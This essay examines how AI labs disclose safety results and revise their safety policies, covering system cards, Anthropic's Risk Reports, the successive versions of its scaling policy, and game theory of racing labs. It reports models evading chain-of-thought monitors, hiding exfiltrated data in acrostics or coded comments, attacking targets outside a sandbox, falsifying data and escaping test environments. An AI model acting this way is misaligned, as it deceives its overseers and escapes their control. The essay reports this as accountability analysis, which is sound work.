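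The American law may nevertheless have considerably improved reporting of the trials that regulators examine most closely. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Of 29 trials without positive results from before the law, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. Of 6 such trials that the law covered, all appeared, one with a misleading interpretation. The second group is very small, and journals were changing their practices over the same years. But sponsors posted results in the registry for all 41 covered trials, positive or not, compared with 10% of the earlier ones.

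Posting results in a registry also lets outsiders check papers against them. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the registry with papers on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases, though many of these discrepancies may be harmless.

An AI lab's promise to publish has less force than these laws, which many sponsors ignored. DeVito's team found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors, and that sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. This is encouraging for large labs. Organisations that report often may have staff whose job it is, which helps more when results go unpublished through neglect than when they are withheld out of embarrassment.

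Publicly counting unreported trials can also prompt a regulator to act. After Bruckner's findings came out in May 2026, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency, which announced measures in July. By November, Bruckner (2026) thought the agency had started to deliver on them, in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. In the United States, Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the Food and Drug Administration sent such letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Outsiders could count the unreported trials only because registries recorded which trials had taken place, and most AI safety tests have no such public record.

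### Google DeepMind and the sparse autoencoders

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published disappointing results about sparse autoencoders, a tool they had spent years on. A sparse autoencoder breaks up a network's internal activity into many signals, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each one matches a concept a person would recognise. If this worked, it would be very useful for safety, because researchers could see what a model was representing. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the signals with.

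Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task: detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that weren't in the detector's training data. They reasoned that if the tool would one day help with something as hard as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, it should already be useful for something. They compared it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied directly to the network's internal activity.

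The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder signal couldn't fit its own training examples. A detector using about 20 signals did well on familiar data, but distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team then trained the autoencoders further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues said they would not have changed direction because of this one task alone, but several other groups had found similar problems. Smith's team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. They kept the tool for exploring mysterious failures. It had helped them find misleading patterns in their dataset, though they thought they could probably have found those in other ways.

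Further studies have supported their pessimism. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also match sparse autoencoders at detecting poor data, though this study is not wholly independent of the earlier one because Neel Nanda is an author of both. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features and tested four leading designs on it. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, so reporting the first figure alone would have been accurate but misleading.

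Google DeepMind published the results in an informal collection of findings that the team didn't think suited a paper. Its interpretability team had published a similar update in 2024, with a mix of early work, replications and negative results. The team credited the monthly updates from Anthropic's team as its inspiration. Informal updates make it much easier to publish failed experiments, which few researchers want to spend months turning into full papers.

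The team publishes negative results by practice, but no standing rule requires it to. It would break no promise if it kept the next failure to itself, and readers can't tell how many failures it has left out. A bad result about a research tool is also fairly easy for a company to release. This one didn't make Gemini, Google's main AI model, look unsafe, and it included the useful finding that linear probes, which need little compute, work well.

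Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports is closer to a standing rule, because it obliges the company to publish certain kinds of bad news, such as missed safety goals. But the obligation covers only the risks of Anthropic's models and how the company manages them, so a researcher whose experiment fails has no duty under the policy to tell anyone outside the company.

### System cards

A lab publishes a system card alongside the model, so it can't wait for a better result without delaying the launch or leaving an obvious gap in the card. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought.

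To measure this, OpenAI had a second model monitor Astra's work and answer questions about what it had done. OpenAI gave the monitor Astra's reasoning alone, its actions alone, or everything. With only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on the older GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In two kinds of test, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol.

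Other findings made this look worse. Astra could do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. In one test, just telling it that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating why the model had gained so much control over what it wrote, and warned that if the trend continued, it would soon be much less confident in its monitoring.

OpenAI also discounted some results that favoured Astra. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because of a test in which both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Sol hid the figures subtly, for example in the first letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI explained that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the violation, and that Astra had no less intent to hide it.

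The card also includes unfavourable findings by outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into a software project. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions prohibited internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute wasn't sure how far that explained its behaviour.

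Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest effort setting, however, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI published that conclusion in the same card where it described Astra as better aligned than Sol.

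OpenAI also put the decline in monitoring among the seven points of its short public summary, where journalists and customers would see it. It argued that the worst results came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. This is a reasonable answer about how Astra behaves now, but OpenAI may still find it harder to notice if a later model behaves worse.

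OpenAI's promise about the future was vaguer than its measurements. It said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, but said it planned to share more in the coming months. When GPT-6.2 Astra was found in November to be better at evading monitors in some tests, outsiders had no figure they could use to judge whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

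The lab also chooses which results go in a card, and readers can't see which tests it ran and left out. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, and warned that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. It makes sense to replace a test that has become too easy, but a lab that changes its tests often can lose the comparison that would have shown a decline.

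Corrections are easier to follow, because OpenAI keeps a dated log at the top of the card. On September 9 it removed a chart from the section on how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, saying that this would reduce confusion, and added examples of that reasoning. The log records the removal, but readers need an old copy of the card to see what the chart showed. In the same update, OpenAI explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which matters because a good score means less if the lab has trained the model on similar tests. On September 22 it revised Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly.

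### Risk Reports

Labs publish system cards when they launch something, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months whether or not there is a launch, and they cover the company as well as its models. Anthropic has to describe the main threats, its test results, and its safeguards and how well they work, then rate the remaining risk. It also has to explain whether and why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which it departed from the practices described in its previous report, which may be the most useful requirement for a reader looking for bad news.

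The August 2026 report disclosed a serious safeguard failure. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first switched on its ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could find the affected conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

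Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged the right conversations. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind existed.

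The gap already existed when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, but the report did not mention it. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. A duty to publish can't make a lab disclose a problem it hasn't noticed, but it did give Anthropic a fixed occasion to make this correction.

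In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic has published no numbers defining terms like "low", but the company did choose the less favourable of two ratings it thought it could defend.

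Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A safeguard for keeping test material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked in. Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair, but did not fix the problems before publishing. It said the first two would have been worth discussing in more detail if there had been more time. Mythos 5 is hardly a neutral reviewer, since Anthropic trained it, but it had access to more of the company's records than most outsiders will, and its criticisms are specific enough for people to follow up.

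A reporting schedule has delays built in. Anthropic's reports describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which was July 15 for the August report. thezvi (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic also has some freedom to decide what counts as a failure. In October, for example, it retired an alignment goal without marking it as met or missed.

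### What labs leave out

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public, and leaves room for other reasons. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic used a somewhat narrower test for commercial material, cutting passages that would reveal sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". METR and an internal review team saw the full text and could comment on the cuts.

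The contents page of the February 2026 report lists an appendix that Anthropic redacted entirely, including its title. In August the company removed a whole incident. According to a review by its own model, the incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic may have had a good reason not to, but the public has no way to assess it.

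Anthropic has changed its rules on redaction since February. It originally promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. By July it promised them to at least 200 employees, with minimally redacted versions for the rest, so fewer employees may be able to check the whole report. It also committed to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for each. Outside reviewers can check some of the material that the public can't see.

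Other labs restrict publication well before a result reaches a public report. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" work in generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Google DeepMind said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

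*Wired* reported a similar complaint about OpenAI in December 2025. People familiar with its economic research said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research, and one of its executives told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. Neither account shows how many papers the companies held back. If both are right about the motive, they describe a clear case of publication bias, since the decision to publish depended on whether a result was welcome.

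Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a method than a result. Google DeepMind can have a legitimate interest in hiding how it trained Gemini, but little in hiding a failed safety test. Methods and results are sometimes hard to separate, because a detailed account of a failure may reveal what the model is for, how the company trained it or what it plans to release. In those cases, the lab could publish the score and withhold the explanation.

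Findings that attackers could exploit need to be published after the problem is fixed. If Anthropic had announced in March 2026 that contractors could use its models without filters against biological weapons, attackers would have learned that they could avoid the filters by becoming contractors. Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it in August. Software researchers often do the same, telling the maker of a program about a flaw and publishing once there is a fix. The delay is easier to trust if the lab has set a limit on it beforehand, because without a limit the lab may put off publishing until people have lost interest.

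A lab that discloses a lot still chooses which questions to answer. In 2026, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had got out of test environments. After Anthropic replied, they complained in a follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the company had not said whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, or whether anyone was responsible for checking the logs. They welcomed Anthropic's promise to investigate further with METR, but pointed out that OpenAI had already published a full technical report on its own incident. The questions they repeated were about what Anthropic's staff had known and when, which test results would not show.

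## Escape clauses and the power to rewrite the policy

A lab that can rewrite its policy whenever it likes has promised less than most readers would assume. It has promised only to follow the current text and, if it also commits to publishing changes, to tell people when that text stops applying. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when whoever made it can get out of it at will. A lab's amendable policy is slightly better because it rules out secret departures. This gives some protection to a customer who can switch suppliers within a week, but very little to a researcher who has already turned down other jobs.

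A lab that finds a rule inconvenient can breach it, amend it, or use an escape clause, a provision that lets the lab set the rule aside in stated circumstances. Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these categories.

In May 2025 Anthropic loosened a security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. This was an amendment because the company changed the text first. If it had left the text unchanged and released the model without meeting the requirement, it would have breached the policy, even with the same security.

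After falling short of its rule requiring a safety margin that could not be measured, Anthropic replaced the margin in October 2024 with a request for informal estimates. The amendment was sensible, but it did not undo the small breach that came before it.

A lab may also want to drop a rule because a rival has moved ahead without one. If its policy has an escape clause for this case, the lab can use it, and readers will have known beforehand when the lab might drop the rule and what it would then have to do. But a lab that can amend its policy freely doesn't need the clause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for a world in which careful developers pause and others press on, although it noted that this situation had "not yet arisen". The escape clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest heavily in making the case for regulation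 to the US government, but the company could rewrite the policy without doing either.

### Nine versions of one policy

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed for a substantial loosening of these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would then act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. It added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

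Thirteen months later, Anthropic adopted something close to the excuse it had rejected. Under version 2.0, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. The clause no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, so an ordinary competitor could trigger it. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, while the first page still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

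The table lists every version up to July 2026. The last column is a judgement.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an emergency exit | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exit; fixed tests give way to a written case that a model is far from the threshold | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Higher thresholds added; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Mixed |
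| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | General promise to pause dropped; Roadmap and Risk Reports added | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold for automated research reworded; freedom to pause stated explicitly | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter |
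| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons and rules for updates between reports revised | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold for automated research narrowed; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Report; all redactions disclosed | Mixed |

Version 2.0 was partly a retreat, but it also contained the rule that led Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 protections the following year.

The changes made just before that launch are harder to defend. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. It explained that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, and the same version did add higher thresholds. But in its public log, Anthropic summarized the changes as "minor updates" and did not mention the dropped promise,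 which it disclosed only in the changelog at the back of the policy.

The May amendment reduced the set of insiders that Anthropic's security had to stop from stealing a model. Version 2.0 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic argued that the danger was large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may well be right, but the argument would have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic chose the narrower exclusion. The approaching launch is therefore the most likely reason for the timing.

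Williams and Freund list the changes in version 3.0. Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make a written case on the risks of misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold.

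The company kept its ASL-3 protections, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its anonymous channel for staff complaints and its yearly outside review of procedures. It added the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and a new category for sabotage by AI systems. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

Anthropic then issued four more versions in under five months. Most of the changes were small, but one clarified the threshold for automated research in a way that could matter. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while other obstacles halve it, so the overall pace stays the same. Under version 3.4, this would not cross the threshold unless the models could also replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which an unchanged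 pace would not indicate. Someone who wanted to know how far the company's research depends on AI would have preferred a threshold that counted the speedup from AI even when the overall pace stayed the same.

### Karnofsky's argument for dropping the pause

Karnofsky argues in part that rigid rules misdirect effort. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the thresholds for ASL-4 and ASL-5 within two years. Staff preparing for those levels could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect. Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

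The critics largely accept this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a discussion quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and concluded that Anthropic should never have published it.

But a bad rule should be replaced with a better one, and some better ones were available. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or to a board vote before it deploys a model above some level of capability. Neither would require the company to guess years ahead which safeguards will work. A spending minimum could still tie up money in the wrong project, but a board vote would not.

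Karnofsky also argues that nobody can foresee the future well enough to make good binding promises. He has a private document on the circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. He points out that Anthropic wrote its policy when the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by now.

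Anthropic failed to foresee both the ambiguity of its biology tests and the unfavourable political climate, but the two don't justify the same changes. It could not have known that the tests would turn out so ambiguous, which is a good reason to change them. The political climate is a weaker reason to change a commitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, objected that people want commitments precisely so that they can rely on them when conditions are bad.

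Poor foresight is also a reason to be careful about removing risks from a policy. Anthropic removed cyberattacks from its policy in February without giving a reason, and its July version still had no threshold for them. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer thought cyberattacks were likely to cause a catastrophe. Six months after the removal, OpenAI delayed Astra because of the danger from its cyber capability.

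Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company might achieve nothing. It risks being a false alarm that makes people doubt later warnings, and he believes some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity and find it easier to raise money. He adds that a call for everyone to stop is more credible from the company in the lead.

Few critics wanted Anthropic to stop merely because it had said it would. Habryka thinks the company should stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the policy. In his view, that would look as if Anthropic had been forced to stop by its own rules and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred others to act.

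Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. OpenAI has since paused training for two weeks in August and still released a leading model in September, so a company can evidently pause briefly and remain competitive. But OpenAI paused at least partly because of a security breach, and the pauses that worried Karnofsky could have lasted years.

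Even if he is right about long pauses, the argument covers only some of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic could have kept promising to write the case on misalignment without falling behind other companies. Williams and Freund also point out that if one company cannot act safely alone, it should push hard for rules that bind all of them. They found Anthropic's efforts to do this weaker than its own reasoning called for.

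### Is amending a policy the same as breaking it?

Anthropic's defenders can say that it never broke the pause commitment. The policy always provided for revision, the company published each new version, and no public evidence shows that it trained or released a model that the pause rule in force at the time would have stopped. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, believes that the company abides by its published policies, and that people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't. Critics who treat an open amendment as no better than a secret breach give labs less reason to be open.

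The critics answer that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as something firmer. Habryka says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it bound them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Most of these conversations were private, but in one public exchange Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, dismissed a critic's doubts about the commitment, saying the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

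Hubinger now says he was claiming only that the policy stated its conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Thomas also thinks this exchange is a poor example, but concedes that the 2023 text and many employees' remarks made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Thomas calls this poor judgement and admits to a share in it. Thomas says the policy played "some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than earlier talk that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities.

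So the defence succeeds for the written policy, but it doesn't help people who relied on what staff told them the policy meant. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the rule but should still answer for having promised it. These views are consistent, because someone who promises two people the same room may be right to turn one of them away, but still owes that person an apology and perhaps the price of a hotel.

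When asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, Karnofsky replied that revising this one had been long and laborious. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of such a policy from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. All of this happened inside the company. In May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 with the public commitment still on its first page. The change was only a proposal then, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. But someone who joined Anthropic that summer because of the pause commitment could not have learned from the public text that the man leading work on the policy wanted to remove it.

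Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change early instead of quietly breaking the rule later, but thinks the company should stop using the word "commitment" and say what it intends instead. Thomas proposed "committed to under this policy" as a compromise. That phrase is accurate if readers know how easily the policy can change, but most people who hear it in a news report won't. Mowshowitz has also promised to say publicly that the pessimists were wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

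Williams and Freund support, with reservations, Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy openly. They prefer it to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports.

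### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI announced its own rewrite while Astra was still awaiting clearance. According to Constantin, the company said on August 18, 2026 that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building.

OpenAI imposed controls stricter than the framework required and said the text would have to be revised to match. The timing looks bad, because the framework's requirement to halt had just become relevant for the first time. But OpenAI did not loosen the rule and then release the model under the new wording. It was still using the framework's old categories when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic, by contrast, relaxed its text before a launch in May 2025.

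OpenAI's announcement gave outsiders some warning but no draft to compare with the existing rules. Until a lab publishes the replacement, outsiders can't be sure how seriously it takes the old version. If someone complains that the lab has not really halted, the lab can reply that everyone knows the rule is out of date.

Safe Superintelligence had no comparable policy to amend. Sutskever co-founded the company in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and it announced one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The founders said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan still had merit but might change, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI in use.

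Those are respectable reasons, and the second is partly about safety. But the original plan was valuable because it would keep the company out of the market even when there were good reasons to enter. The company had announced no procedure for changing the plan, so employees and investors who had chosen the company because of the plan could learn from an interview that the founder was reconsidering.

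### Making amendments harder

A lab can keep the power to correct its rules while making that power harder to abuse. The table compares four ways to do this with Anthropic's position in July 2026.

| Device | Anthropic's position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Publishes changes by the day they take effect | Delays good changes as well as bad ones |
| Published comparison of versions | Changelog for every version, marked-up text for some | Informs readers but stops nothing |
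| Consent of a second body | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Depends on who sits on it |
| Stricter at once, looser only after a delay | None | Someone has to decide which changes are looser |

Anthropic used to promise slightly more notice. In version 2.0 it promised to update the public text before any change took effect, but it now allows itself to publish on the same day. If a 30-day notice period had applied in 2025, the insider amendment of May 14 would have taken effect on June 13, 22 days after Claude Opus 4 launched. Anthropic could have delayed the launch, met the older standard, found a temporary measure that gave equal protection, or openly broken its rule. Most likely it would have dealt with the problem a month earlier. Version 3.0 took a year to prepare, so 30 days of public notice would have been very little burden.

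Marked-up comparisons help readers most when a change is large, but by May 2026 Anthropic had listed them only for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which dropped the most important promises. For a complete rewrite, a table showing each old promise beside its replacement, or the word "removed", would be easier to read than a word-by-word comparison. It would also have made Anthropic account for the missing line on cyberattacks.

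The Long-Term Benefit Trust already has a veto over some narrower matters. It approves the choice of outside reviewers, and both it and the board must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from other companies' models. The board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent by changing a few words of the policy.

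The most promising device is to let a lab tighten a rule at once but loosen it only after a delay. Suppose a rule is holding up a launch worth v dollars a day, and the lab would need T days to comply. If it can amend the rule immediately, it gains vT. If a looser rule takes effect only after N days, the gain falls to

v × (T − N), or nothing if N is at least T

If amendments take effect only after 90 days, a lab that could comply in 60 gains nothing by amending, however much the launch is worth. A fixed penalty, by contrast, stops deterring a lab once launching early is worth more than the penalty. But if compliance would take 1,000 days, amending still saves 910 of them. The delay would therefore discourage last-minute changes like the one in May 2025, but it would have done almost nothing to save the pause commitment, since Anthropic saw no way to meet the higher security levels for years.

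A 90-day delay is too long if a rule turns out to be dangerous, for example because it prevents the lab from shipping an urgent repair. The lab could allow an immediate exception with the Trust's consent, and the exception would lapse after a month unless it was confirmed through the normal procedure.

Deciding what counts as loosening is harder. Version 3.4 narrowed the research threshold, reduced the number of employees guaranteed the full Risk Report, and required Anthropic to disclose every redaction. The company would have to split a mixed revision like this and let the stricter changes take effect first. When people disagree about whether a change loosens the policy, as they could about the research threshold, the safer default is to treat it as loosening and wait.

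The waiting period also has to apply to changes to the waiting period itself. Otherwise a lab under pressure could delete it and loosen the rule on the same day. If any cut to the period takes effect only after the existing period has passed, a lab in a hurry has to break its own rule openly, and anyone can see this by comparing the dates.

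## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

The main reason Anthropic gave for amending its policy was that rivals might not hold back, and making a policy harder to amend does not address that problem. A lab that slows down alone can lose customers, researchers and influence while everyone else's models stay as dangerous as before. Anthropic feared that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem, in which every lab may race even though they would all prefer that everyone held back.

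### Two labs

Suppose there are only two labs, and each has to choose between holding back and racing before it knows what the other will do. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let h be the chance that B holds back. On average, A gets 4h from holding back and 3h + (1 − h) = 2h + 1 from racing. Holding back is at least as good when

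4h ≥ 2h + 1, or h ≥ 1/2

Lab A should hold back if it thinks Lab B is at least 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Neither lab gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own, so a believable promise is enough to get both to hold back, even without a penalty.

The 50% figure is sensitive to the payoffs and the number of rivals. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, A needs to be at least 83% sure that B will hold back. If a lab has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the result by racing, each must be about 84% likely to hold back for there to be a 50% chance that all four do, assuming their choices are independent (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

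If the payoff for racing alone in the original table rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, racing is worth 5h + (1 − h) = 4h + 1, which is always 1 more than holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. A bare promise to hold back doesn't help, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

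The labs could escape this situation with an enforceable agreement. A penalty of 2 for racing against a rival that keeps its word would reduce the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3 and restore the first game. If only half of all breaches were detected, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect.

Which game the labs are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe. Leaders who expect a reckless race to end badly even for the winner will put the payoff for winning closer to 3, while those who think the danger is small, or that others will bear most of it, will put it closer to 5. Evidence of danger can therefore make cooperation easier without any change in the law.

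### The clauses labs have written

Anthropic's February 2026 policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which the February text defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. OpenAI has two such clauses, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its 2018 Charter.

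| Clause | Evidence that triggers it | What the lab says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
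| Anthropic: a better safeguard | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI: a careless rival | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, on conditions |
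| OpenAI: the Charter | A safety-minded project is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first | Stop competing and start helping |

In the first game, the right strategy is to hold back if the others do, and Anthropic's careful-rivals clause comes close to that. But both of Anthropic's promises to delay stop applying if even one careless competitor is close behind. Outsiders would most want a promise in that situation, but Anthropic thinks that is when a promise would do the least good.

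Two labs that both adopted the careful-rivals clause could still end up racing. Each would have to delay only after it had strong evidence that the other was safe, so each could wait for the other to go first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrations that outsiders can follow, and hopes competitors will do the same. It concedes that without such demonstrations it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its own judgement.

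Anthropic's executives make that judgement, but they need the board's and the Trust's approval to rely heavily on marginal risk, the risk one lab adds to what others already pose. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and cites its low marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing and report what it did to encourage regulation.

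OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer is careless. To use it, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every lab had this clause, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

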